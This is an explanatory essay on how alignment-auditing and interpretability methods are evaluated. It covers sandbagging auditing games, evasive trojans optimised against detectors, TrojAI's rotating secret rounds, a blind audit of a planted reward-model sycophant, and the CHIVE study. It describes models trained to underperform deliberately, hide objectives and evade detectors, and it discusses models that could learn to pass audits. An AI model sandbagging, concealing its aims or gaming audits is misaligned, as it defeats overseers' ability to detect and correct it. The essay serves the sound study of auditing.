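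The line between sandbaggers and decoys was also less clear than the answer key suggests. In *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, an informal commentary, Taylor, Black and colleagues point out that a password-locked model and an ordinary model that needs better prompting have the same structure, in that each does better in some circumstances than in others. They say they should have either trained the decoys beforehand to rule out hidden ability or required the sandbaggers to represent themselves as deliberately underperforming.

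They suspect that Cedar and Oak lacked such a self-image because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model rather than to follow an instruction to do badly. Tarun, one of the sandbaggers from the trial game, had learned to follow such an instruction and was easier to catch. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, targets that learned from another model's answers were also harder to read.

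They recommend using outsiders for one of the teams in future games, since keeping secrets within a single group was burdensome, and having several blue teams. Ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate how often any method would succeed.

### Later tests on Cedar and Oak

Shenoy and colleagues later applied an introspection adapter to the two sandbaggers, Cedar and Oak, and asked them about themselves. Neither model's answers matched its true description, so the researchers instead counted any claim of sandbagging-like behaviour. Such claims appeared in 33.0% of answers from Cedar and Oak, compared with 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models, which do not sandbag.

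This signal is real but weak. A single answer claiming sandbagging multiplies the odds that the model is a sandbagger by about 2.1 (33.0/15.8). In a game where two in five models are sandbaggers, it would raise the probability from 40% to about 58%. Asking more questions would help less than this suggests, because answers from the same model tend to repeat the same claims. The 33.0% is also a score on development targets, given how Shenoy and colleagues chose this adapter's training mix. They couldn't try the adapter on the game's decoys because it works only on Llama 3.3 70B fine-tunes.

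The untouched Llama 3.3 70B would be a better control. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that this model gave false confessions to three of 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Two of those confessions, that it was trained to imitate a weaker model on evaluations and that it sandbags on hacking exercises when it has tools, closely match Cedar and Oak. An auditor who got the same two confessions from the real sandbaggers would have learned almost nothing, because their base model gives them too.

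### Trojans optimised against known detectors

The most direct evidence on optimising targets against a detector comes from a 2022 competition with much smaller networks, described in *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023). The competition included a track for evasive trojans. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that a network shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular patch of pixels. In this track, each entrant submitted 200 trojaned networks that classified handwritten digits. The organisers ran three known detectors on them and ranked entrants by the best detector's score, with the lowest score winning.

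The score was AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random trojaned network as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50%. The best detector scored 94.1% on standard trojans, 73.9% on the organisers' own evasive trojans and 49.3% on the winning entry.

Even this score could mislead, because a detector that scores 20% would score 80% if its verdicts were reversed. Two of the three detectors were fixed in advance, and entrants had an incentive to push their scores below 50%, which left the entrants' trojans detectable once the verdicts were reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say the winning entries were still harder to detect than the organisers' trojans after allowing for this. The third detector, which was trained on the submitted networks themselves, fell to chance.

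In the final round, the organisers built new trojans using the method of one of the top three teams and invited entrants to detect them. Three established detectors scored between 49.0% and 60.3%. Two entrants scored 100%, one of them with a classifier that read the networks' weights directly.

Trojans that had looked almost undetectable were therefore easy to detect with a different tool. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that evading existing detectors is no strong assurance of evading new ones. The perfect scores also need caution, because this kind of classifier learns from labelled examples, which here were presumably networks built with the same evasive method. It may have overfitted to that method by learning to recognise its particular mark on the weights. The competition did not test the classifier on trojans made with another team's evasive method.

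A 2023 edition moved to language models. Entrants received the trojans' outputs and had to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that finding some input that produced the output was much easier than recovering the trigger the organisers had planted. So an investigator can find something true about a target and still get little credit for it.

### Worst-case and typical-case scores

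Two different scores are at stake. Let p(m, R) be the success rate of method m on targets built with recipe R. If w_R is the share of real cases that resemble recipe R, the typical-case score is

Σ w_R · p(m, R),

and the worst-case score is the smallest p(m, R) over all the recipes under consideration. Ordinary testbeds estimate the first badly because nobody knows the weights. Adversarial targets are an attempt at the second. But a red team tries only some recipes, so the lowest score it finds is at best an upper limit on the true worst case.

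Targets designed to resist detection are an attempt at the worst case only for the methods the red team was trying to defeat. Suppose two methods are equally good overall, with success rates that average 50% and vary from recipe to recipe with a standard deviation of 10 points. A red team tries ten recipes and keeps the one on which the first method does worst. If success rates are normally distributed, the lowest of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so the first method will score about 35% on the chosen targets. This is the same selection effect that inflates scores when developers keep the best of several methods, but here it lowers the score. If the second method's success rates are unrelated to the first's, it will still score about 50%. A benchmark built this way would therefore rank a new method 15 points above an equally good old one that the red team had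 targeted.

Making targets harder to detect is also only useful up to a point. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* discusses trojans that could be provably undiscoverable under cryptographic assumptions, and suggests that the organisers may have made their problem easier than necessary. If a testbed contained only undiscoverable trojans, every method would fail and the scores wouldn't help anyone choose between them. Testbed designers therefore have to decide which kinds of concealment are plausible enough to include.

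Natural training may never produce the concealment that defeated the blue team. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when and how to underperform. Taylor and colleagues expect that a real sandbagging model would probably have to work this out for itself, so an auditor might catch it by reading its reasoning. Unlike Cedar and Oak, it might also resist attempts to restore its performance. The game may therefore make sandbagging look harder to detect and easier to remove than it would be in a real model.

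The best reply is that auditors can't treat concealment as another rare recipe. Suppose one harmful model in ten conceals its aims well, and an audit catches 80% of the others but only 20% of these. The audit's typical-case score is 74%, but concealing models make up 31% of those it misses, about three times their share of the original group. If developers retrain models until the models pass the audit, they may teach some of them to conceal their aims. A capable model could also choose its behaviour to pass, based on the tools it expected the audit to use. No fixed set of weights w_R describes that situation, so the score against a determined opponent becomes more relevant than the typical-case score.

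This reply justifies testing against adversarial targets, but it doesn't make every failure on them informative. If a method succeeds against a red team that knew about it and had time to respond, that is good evidence that it doesn't depend on an obvious shortcut. If it fails, we know that a model can defeat it, but not how likely such a model is to arise. Knowing that such a model is possible may be reason enough for an auditor to look further before deciding that a clean result justifies releasing a powerful model, but it is much less useful to a researcher choosing which of two tools to improve.

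Builders could make these scores easier to interpret by releasing an ordinary and a hardened version of each target that show the behaviour equally often, along with decoys that went through the same hardening. They should also state what the red team knew and how long it had. A fair comparison of two methods would need to give a red team the same amount of time against each, and would need repeating whenever a method changes substantially. That takes a lot of work. In the sandbagging game, the blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, not counting the trial game or the red team's work.

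## Do secret or regularly replaced targets prevent overfitting?

A team that can keep scoring new versions of its method on hardened targets can fit the method to them as easily as to ordinary ones. Builders can limit this by keeping the targets secret, so that developers never see the models or the answers, or by replacing old targets with new ones at regular intervals.

Secrecy stops developers from studying a target by hand, writing its behaviour into a prompt or training a model on the answer key. But a team that sees only the scores can still pick the version of its method that happens to suit those targets. Replacing the targets regularly removes that advantage and eventually makes leaked answers useless. Neither measure helps much against a method that exploits habits the targets' builders carry over from one set to the next.

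### The blind auditing game

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic relied on secrecy when they gave the reward-model sycophant to four teams of researchers who knew nothing about its objective or training. The separate team that had trained the model graded their reports. To succeed, a team had to trace one odd habit, ending poems with lines about the poem itself, to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases. Its report also had to list more than 90% of those biases.

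| Team | Access | Found the objective? | Hours with someone working | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | No | over 14 | over 70 |

All three successful teams found the synthetic documents about reward models, which made up one in 10,000 text sequences in the pre-training data they received. Team 4 had no training data and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It could have won in principle, because the model would list all 52 biases when asked about the fictional Oxford study that had supposedly discovered them. The teams differed too much in size and background for the game to rank their methods.

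Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team. On the first day, a member in New York found the documents within 90 minutes, before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up. To keep the answer secret, the organisers split the team so that everyone who hadn't seen the solution could carry on.

Keeping the target secret also didn't remove clues left by how it was built. Team 3 first found the documents by searching the training data for "Carlos Mendoza", a name it had noticed in another example. The language model that wrote the documents often reused invented names, so the search turned up a different Carlos Mendoza in a document about reward models. This shortcut probably didn't change the result, since the team had already gotten the model it was studying to mention reward models and was about to search for that phrase.

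*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a blog post about automating alignment audits, notes that people can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, and that expert auditors vary in skill and are hard to recruit.

### Resetting the agent but not its designers

Agents remove that obstacle because an investigator agent starts each run with no memory of the last one. Sheshadri and colleagues credit earlier work with making the auditing game repeatable by replacing the human teams with agents. Researchers can run the repeatable game throughout a project to see whether their method is improving.

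Resetting an agent clears its memory between runs, but the people who build it remember every result. If they read that it missed the chocolate bias and add a line to its prompt about checking recipes, the next run starts with that knowledge. Resetting also doesn't help once the underlying model's training data include the published answer. A human team's first attempt gives one result that nobody has tuned, whereas an agent can give thousands, but all except the first few are scores on targets used to develop it.

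### TrojAI's rotating rounds

Trojan detection is the longest-running precedent for keeping targets secret and regularly replacing them. In 2020, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the TrojAI programme to develop detectors for trojaned networks. NIST, the US standards institute, built the networks and ran the tests. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes more than two dozen rounds, which began with image classifiers and later covered language models, reinforcement learning and malware detection.

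A typical round had three sets of networks, and about half of the networks were trojaned. Teams received the training set. NIST withheld the test set because people might have solved it by hand. Roughly every 12 hours, teams could submit a detector, which NIST ran on the test set using machines cut off from the internet. A public leaderboard showed the score. NIST kept a third set, the holdout, to check whether repeated submissions had fitted the detectors to the test set.

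To pass the first round, a detector needed a cross-entropy loss below 0.3465, half of what it would get by giving every network a 50% chance of being trojaned. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports holdout results for the five submissions that had passed on the test set. Three passed again, with losses between 0.22 and 0.28, and the other two failed, with losses of 0.40 and 0.41. NIST concluded that the teams collectively had not overfitted to the test set. The two failures are weak evidence against that, because both missed the threshold by less than their margins of error, which were about 0.12. NIST then published the test and holdout networks and moved on to the second round.

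Reese and colleagues later did a fuller check of the fourth round, from February 2021, by following three teams' successive submissions. Detectors often did better on the training networks than on either the hidden test set or the hidden holdout set. But they did not do significantly better on the test set than on the holdout, so repeated submissions had not fitted them to the test networks.

Changing the round made much more difference. Reese and colleagues tested detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on networks from the other two rounds, and many that did well on their own round did poorly on the others. Examples include the ARM-UCSD team's third-round detectors, which carried over poorly to the second and fourth rounds, and TrinitySRITrojAI's fourth-round detectors, which did not do well on the second or third.

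Overfitting to a round only partly explains the failures. The rounds also differed in difficulty, and teams had trained their detectors on one round without claiming that they would work on others. Cross-entropy loss may also exaggerate the failures, because a detector can rank another round's networks fairly well and still score badly if its probabilities are too extreme. TrojAI later made AUROC its main measure, partly because teams were spending so much time adjusting their probabilities to lower the loss.

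One team's detectors did become more general. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's second-round submissions did poorly on the fourth round, but some of its fourth-round submissions also did well on the second round and reasonably well on the third. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme. The team may have developed a better method, or it may have learned from seeing more kinds of network.

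In their final lessons, Reese and colleagues describe overfitting to the training data, or even to the characteristics of a round, as a constant challenge. Many detectors handled new network architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate and number of passes used to train a network. They take this as a sign of how much effort teams put into tuning for each round.

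Rotation can therefore reward specialisation, because if every round comes with 1,000 labelled examples, the easiest way to score highly is to refit the detector to the new recipe. TrojAI later released far fewer training networks, in some cases only one clean and one trojaned, to encourage more general methods. NIST warns in its leaderboard guide that results apply only to the dataset tested and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality".

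### Earlier competitions with secret triggers

Interpretability researchers have also used secret trojans, though in older and much smaller models. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier and tested whether interpretability tools helped people discover the triggers, which were small patches, visual styles or natural objects. The study covered 16 tools that highlight the important parts of an image and seven that generate new images to reveal what a network responds to.

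*The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) used these 12 trojans and asked entrants to find four more whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. Entrants couldn't look up the answers, but they knew a lot about how the trojans had been made. All four secret triggers were natural objects, planted in the same network as the public ones. The public objects were a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut, and the secret ones were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Someone who guessed more food and cutlery might have named two of the four without examining the network. The organisers describe finding trojans as a basic sanity check for interpretability tools.

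The 2023 competition on language-model trojans gives clearer evidence that keeping targets secret doesn't hide how they were made. Entrants could learn from example triggers. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, the best methods reached a recall of about 0.16 on the secret triggers, and a baseline that sampled sentences resembling the examples did about as well.

### Designing a rotating suite

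A suite for investigator agents could reuse much of TrojAI's setup. The organisers would first build more targets than the opening round needs, using several recipes, and check the behaviour rates before running any method. They would then randomly assign each behaviour either to round 1 or to a set of anchor targets, which they would score in every round and keep secret for as long as possible. Exam boards similarly repeat some questions to compare papers from different years. Because the assignment is random, the anchors would be as difficult, on average, as the targets in round 1.

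Each round also needs clean models to catch false reports. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on two benign models and three trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither benign model.

Teams would submit complete methods for the organisers to run and would get back one overall score per submission, but never their scores on the anchors. The organisers could limit the feedback further with the Ladder or a reusable holdout, but the simplest protection is to allow very few submissions. With 14 behaviours and the error assumed earlier, trying three equally good versions would raise the best score by about 4 points, and trying 60 by about 12. TrojAI's rules allowed roughly 60 submissions a month, but its fourth round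 had 288 test networks, so each score was much less noisy.

Entrants in the 2022 trojan competition could make five submissions a day on a set of validation networks, where scores did not count towards the final ranking, but only five in total on the test networks that did count (*Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2022). This is a useful compromise, and a rotating suite could use its retired targets for the same kind of practice.

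At the end of each round, the organisers would publish the targets, training data and answers. Outsiders could then look for mistakes such as AuditBench's data bug, which might go unnoticed for years in a permanently secret suite. Before any team adapts to round 2, the organisers would run the teams' final versions from round 1, unchanged, on the new targets. The difference between the old and new scores is the measured gap. The organisers would also replace a few anchors each round, keeping enough old ones to compare rounds.

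### When a score falls from 60% to 45%

In an invented example, a team's final version scores 60% on round 1 and, unchanged, 45% on round 2. The team may have overfitted to round 1, or round 2 may be harder. The organisers can't tell which from these two scores, so they look at the anchors, where the same version scores 50%.

Nobody chose versions by their anchor scores, and the anchors should be about as difficult as the round 1 targets. The 10-point drop from 60% on round 1 to 50% on the anchors is therefore an estimate of overfitting to the round 1 targets. The team hadn't tuned on the anchors or round 2, so the further 5-point drop on round 2 suggests that its targets are harder.

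With so few behaviours, both differences could easily be due to chance, because success can vary widely between targets. In the 2024 image competition, the share of people who recognised a trigger from one entry's pictures ranged from 3% to 92% across the 12 public trojans. If success rates vary between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 points, the difference between two sets of 14 behaviours has a standard error of about 11 points. Reducing that to 3 points would require 200 behaviours in each set.

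Running the team's first version alongside the final one is much cheaper:

| Targets | First version | Final version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, used in development | 38% | 60% | 22 points |
| Anchors | 38% | 50% | 12 points |
| Round 2 | 33% | 45% | 12 points |

The first version also scores 5 points lower on round 2 than on the anchors, which supports the conclusion that round 2 is harder. The final version's gain over the first is 10 points larger on round 1 than on targets the team never tuned on. Comparing gains cancels most of the variation in difficulty, because a hard behaviour usually lowers both scores. If the two versions' errors have a correlation of 0.9, as in the earlier example of similar prompts, and both have a standard deviation of 19 points, the standard deviation of the gains across behaviours is about 8.5 points. Sixteen behaviours per set would then be as informative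 as 200 without the first version's scores.

The table also shows that the method improved, since the new version scored 45% on round 2 and the old one would have scored 33%. A team that saw only its score fall from 60% to 45% might abandon the new version.

### New targets from an unchanged generator

The 12-point gain could still come entirely from exploiting the recipe. If the organisers build every target with the same generator, a better way to decode the constant shift in a model's activations would raise the score equally on round 1, the anchors and round 2. Testing on new decision rules, which a generator like Pando's can supply indefinitely, can't show whether a method depends on how the models learned the rules.

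TrojAI's image rounds are a real case. Someone who had only the holdout results would have concluded that overfitting was a minor problem.

A rotating suite therefore needs new recipes as well as new behaviours. To separate the effects of the two changes, the organisers should plant some of the new behaviours twice, once with an old recipe and once with a new one, and match how often the behaviour occurs. They should then compare the final version's gain over the first version under each recipe.

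### Cost, leaks and who would run it

Replacing targets takes a lot of compute. NIST built 19,264 networks for TrojAI's datasets and another 28,235 that either missed the accuracy requirements or were surplus. The fourth image round had 1,583 networks, including 288 in the holdout. A language-model round in April 2024 had 12 training networks, 12 test networks and no holdout. LoRA adapters would reduce the compute needed to plant new targets, but integrated recipes require rerunning a whole stage of training.

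Reese and colleagues ran detectors on networks that had been rejected because their triggers worked less reliably than the rules required. In a question-answering round, the median AUROC fell by less than 0.05. In the April 2024 round, the four best detectors had perfect scores on the official test set, but on 12 networks with weaker trojans their results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. This doesn't prove overfitting, because weaker trojans may be harder to detect. But a suite that includes only strongly expressed behaviours can make a detector look better than it is.

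Investigator agents also create leaks that NIST could avoid. NIST disconnected its machines from the internet, but an agent that runs on a commercial model has to send the target's answers to the company that operates the model. The organisers could negotiate terms that forbid the company from keeping these answers, or they could accept only agents that run on open models, which might exclude the strongest agents. Because a transcript can reveal the target's behaviour, they would also have to withhold the agents' transcripts, which developers would find more useful than a score. The anchors give some warning of a leak. If a new version of an agent improves far more on the anchors than on fresh targets from the same recipe, its developers or its underlying model may have learned the answers.

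Public testbeds can't become secret again. Anthropic has released all 56 AuditBench targets, and Sheshadri and colleagues have published their copy of the sycophant with its datasets. Both remain useful for practice.

Whoever runs the suite needs long-term funding and should have no method of their own to promote. A government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the sandbagging game, could plausibly do this. An AI developer could build more realistic recipes because it knows more about how unwanted behaviours might arise in its own training. However, it would often be judging its own tools or an agent that runs on its own model.

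Several organisations could also share the work. Each would plant a few targets using its own recipe and have its methods scored only on the others' targets. Each would then have to keep its secrets only from the other organisations, not from its own staff as in the sandbagging game. The recipes would also vary more than a single team's could.

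## Can scores be checked against behaviours that nobody planted?

Held-out targets, hardened targets and secret suites all evaluate methods on models that somebody built to contain the answer. They can show that a score depends on particular targets or on some steps of a recipe, but they don't measure C, the success rate on unplanted behaviours, because unplanted behaviours have no answer key. Checking scores against these behaviours requires another source of right answers. Researchers can run experiments on an ordinary model and test whether a tool helps people predict the results. They can also test whether parts of a model that supposedly do the same job can replace each other.

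### Experiments on ordinary mistakes

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which looks for odd behaviour in a model's answers to ordinary prompts and edits the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model, to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so with the inputs 10 and 2 it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses. When an agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only 1 of 30. When the agent removed the rest of the script, the error rate remained high, at about 93%. The error therefore came from the parameter names rather than the surrounding code.

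CHIVE automates the whole search. It collects 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 flags unexpected behaviours and writes a yes-or-no question to detect each one, and that question stays fixed. An agent then runs roughly 10 to 15 experiments, each with an edited prompt and 30 new responses. A judge discards investigations whose experiments don't support the proposed cause.

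The agent's written explanation might still be partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues don't score with it. They turn the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because the agent thought those edits were worth testing.

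For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues kept 1,294 of them after balancing true and false claims and removing those with vague mechanisms, results that did not reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once. For a second model, Qwen3 8B, 1,320 investigations left 1,497 claims.

### Three tools that added nothing

Karvonen and colleagues scored a tool by giving a predictor agent the original conversation and one claim, then asking how likely the claim was to be true. The baseline agent saw nothing else, while other agents could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target's activations. They could not edit the prompt or steer the model, since that would amount to running the experiment.

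The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and natural-language autoencoders (NLAs). In an NLA, one network describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. The scores below are AUROCs for telling true claims about Gemma from false ones.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
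| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools didn't help on Qwen3 8B either. Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls and the amount of output per call, and had Claude Fable 5 optimise each tool's prompts and settings overnight, but found no improvement.

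The tools added nothing even when the baseline had more room for improvement. One version, with a reasoning model as the target, included only the 933 claims about which the baseline agent was unsure, and that agent's score fell to 0.78.

The NLA's descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the predictor could already see both in the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 true claims, and only three came with an explicit statement that the feature caused the behaviour. The NLA also made the predictor more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. The predictor's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the two changes roughly cancelled out.

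In one case, Gemma needed a Twitch channel name that the user had not given, so it copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one. The predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

The NLA would have looked impressive without the conversation-only baseline. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the same released NLA for Gemma in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. A language model given only the NLA's descriptions picked the true continuation of a text from ten options 98.2% of the time, but the source text contradicted or failed to support 76.3% of the claims in those descriptions. The descriptions contain a lot of information about the text, but someone who already has the text doesn't need it.

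### Planted behaviours, or a different question?

Karvonen and colleagues contrast their result with earlier tests on planted targets, where they say the same kinds of tools clearly helped. They think narrow fine-tuning explains the difference. If researchers train a model to keep a word secret, an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the prompt. Ordinary mistakes usually come from something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so no such concept stands out.

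This explanation fits the constant shift that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. But the tasks also differ, since an AuditBench agent has to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas a CHIVE predictor already knows the behaviour and has to judge a proposed cause. An activation oracle could be good at discovering behaviours and useless for judging causes on any model, whether or not the behaviour was planted. CHIVE's result is therefore not an estimate of C, because C requires the scoring procedure to stay the same. The earlier results were also less uniform than the contrast suggests, since AuditBench's white-box tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat on targets with KTO concealment.

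CHIVE scores may also understate the value of tools that reveal surprising causes. Every claim concerns an edit that Claude thought of, so the test omits causes that would not occur to a language model. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that such causes are common. They took four published cases in which an NLA had suggested why a model misbehaved or how it had planned an answer, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. For each case, both models included the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. This is a useful no-access control, but it covers only four cases, and people who knew the answers wrote the descriptions.

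The behaviours are also mostly simple. Karvonen and colleagues note in their blog post about the work that developers more often use these tools to ask what a model believed, for example whether it knew it was hiding something. No prompt edit cleanly answers that question. The researchers still recommend treating causal claims based on the tools' outputs as only "suggestive evidence".

Even a correct prediction about behaviour does not confirm a mechanism, since two different computations can respond the same way to every edit anyone tries. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) shows a similar problem with faithfulness, a score for how well a proposed circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. It compared pairs of circuits from the same discovery method on InterpBench networks, whose true circuits are known. The worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 2.5% to 16.2% of comparisons,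 depending on the method. For one method, the rate rose from 8.4% to 51.9% when the test replaced activations with zeros instead of values from other prompts.

Two other studies test methods on behaviour that no interpretability researcher planted. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tried to detect sycophancy, cheating on coding tasks and similar behaviour in Qwen3.6 27B. An activation oracle averaged an AUROC of 0.796, below the 0.828 of a more capable model that only read the conversations. The oracle worked alone, so the comparison does not show whether it would have helped the other model.

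*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen3 models, which learned in training to conceal what they know about sensitive topics. The training was deliberate, but it was meant to censor the models, not to test interpretability methods, and researchers can check the concealed facts. An ordinary language model that classified the answers came close to the upper limit for detecting lies, and probes on activations did about as well with less compute. This leaves little room for a more elaborate tool to do better, but it shows that a method using activations can work on a behaviour nobody planted.

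### Swapping parts of the model

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that uses the model's internals and needs no planted answer. If an agent says that two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output.

An attention head has one set of weights that determines which positions it attends to and another that determines what information it passes on. For each pair of heads, Haklay and colleagues swap each set separately and compare the model's next-word probabilities before and after. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

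dist(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_attend + √JSD_pass),

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They average over 40 prompts.

They then score the agent's grouping. If a is a head's average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group, its silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b).

Suppose that heads X and Y both copy the right name to the end of the sentence, while head Z suppresses the wrong one. X is 0.1 from Y and 0.4 from Z. If the agent groups X with Y, X scores (0.4 − 0.1)/0.4, or 0.75. If it groups X with Z and leaves Y by itself, X scores −0.75. The grouping's score is the average over all heads.

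Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's groupings, those of the researchers who first analysed each circuit, and random groupings. They also computed Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, between the silhouette scores of automated groupings and their agreement with the published groupings.

| Task | Random | Published | Agent (average) | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
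| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.38 |

The published groupings always score higher than random ones, so the measure detects something real. How well it ranks automated groupings varies a lot. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.74 means the measure and the published answer agree on which of two groupings is better 87% of the time. With a τ of 0.32 they agree 66% of the time, and with 0.03 barely more than half the time. The near-zero result is for Pythia, where at least one published label looks doubtful, so the error could be in the experts' labels instead of the measure. Networks with planted circuits could help settle which is wrong if some of their heads are known to do the same job.

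The measure covers only attention heads, which leaves out the MLPs that make up a third of the greater-than circuit. It also ignores the descriptions of the groups, so an agent that correctly puts X and Y together gets the same score for "moves information between words" as for an exact account of what they do. It does not detect memorisation, so an agent that recites the published IOI groups would earn the experts' score. Two heads may also be interchangeable on these prompts only because neither affects the output much. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept.

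### Fitting a method to the outside check

Developers can select and train on these checks as they do on planted targets. CHIVE's data are public, and Karvonen and colleagues used claims from the same pipeline to train models. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then repeated the experiment with claims about Llama. In both experiments, the two models predicted new claims equally well, even though the claims were about only one of them, and both roughly matched Opus.

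A model can score well on CHIVE by learning which edits tend to matter, without any access to the target's internals. An activation oracle trained on CHIVE claims might score higher for that reason alone. The fair baseline would be a model trained on the same claims but shown only the conversation.

This learning may still be useful. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* used CHIVE's procedure to generate some of its training questions. That stage of training, which also included multiple-choice questions, raised the model's average AUROC on held-out tests of other kinds from 0.719 to 0.823 when the model reasoned before answering.

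CHIVE is also much cheaper to refresh than a planted suite. An evaluation run costs about $3,300 in Claude fees, plus the cost of running the target, and each run can use different prompts or a different target. But new claims from the same pipeline would still reflect its screening instructions and the hypotheses Claude generates. Petri-generated conversations, which Karvonen and colleagues used to test their trained models, are a helpful second source.

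Interchangeability is easier to exploit. Haklay and colleagues suggest using it to choose the most coherent of several runs, but the chosen run's score is then no longer an independent check. On the acronym task, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30, above its average of −0.02 and the experts' 0.16. That grouping may be better, or it may have scored highest of the 15 by chance. An agent that could measure the distances itself could group the heads by distance alone and score well without knowing what any of them does.

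### Ranking the same tools on both kinds of behaviour

The most direct test of planted targets would rank the same tools on planted and unplanted behaviours and measure how well the two rankings agree. No published study appears to have done this for investigator agents' tools. Karvonen and colleagues compare their results with earlier ones only qualitatively.

Software engineers have made the equivalent comparison for tools that locate bugs. *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2017) tested seven techniques on 2,995 artificial faults, made by automatically altering working code, and on 310 real faults from the same projects.

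| Faults | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Artificial | Metallaxis, Op2, DStar, Ochiai, Barinel, Tarantula, MUSE |
| Real | DStar, Ochiai, Barinel and Tarantula (tied), Op2, Metallaxis, MUSE |

Of the 21 pairs of techniques, six kept their order on real faults, nine reversed it and six were tied. Pearson and colleagues also checked ten published claims that one technique beats another. On real faults, four were reversed and the other six showed no significant difference. The smaller number of real faults might explain why some differences weren't significant, but it doesn't explain the reversals.

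Metallaxis, which did best on artificial faults, alters each line of code and checks which test results change. The artificial faults were made by much the same kind of alteration, which may have favoured the technique. This similarity can't fully explain its result, because MUSE also alters code and came last on both artificial and real faults.

In interpretability, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to this design. It scores circuit-finding methods on four ordinary tasks and on one model trained to contain a known circuit. But it measures faithfulness on the ordinary tasks and recovery of the true connections on the planted circuit, so if the rankings differed, the cause could be the planting or the change of measure, particularly since faithfulness can favour the worse circuit. Scoring the planted model by faithfulness as well would separate the two causes, though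 one planted circuit is too few for a general conclusion.

For investigator agents, researchers could ask CHIVE's question about planted targets. One AuditBench target favours Anthropic researchers, so a suitable claim would be that its feedback changes when the user's mention of Anthropic is deleted. If activation oracles helped with such claims but not with ordinary mistakes of similar difficulty, planting would probably be the reason. If they helped with neither, CHIVE's null result would have more to do with the question it asks than with the absence of planting. The planted targets should come from several recipes, because the tools' scores depend heavily on the recipe.

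The comparison also needs more than three tools, because two random rankings of three tools are identical one time in six. With six tools, that falls to one time in 720. Some of the tools must also beat the baseline on unplanted behaviours. None did in CHIVE's main results, so there is no meaningful order to compare with a ranking on planted targets.
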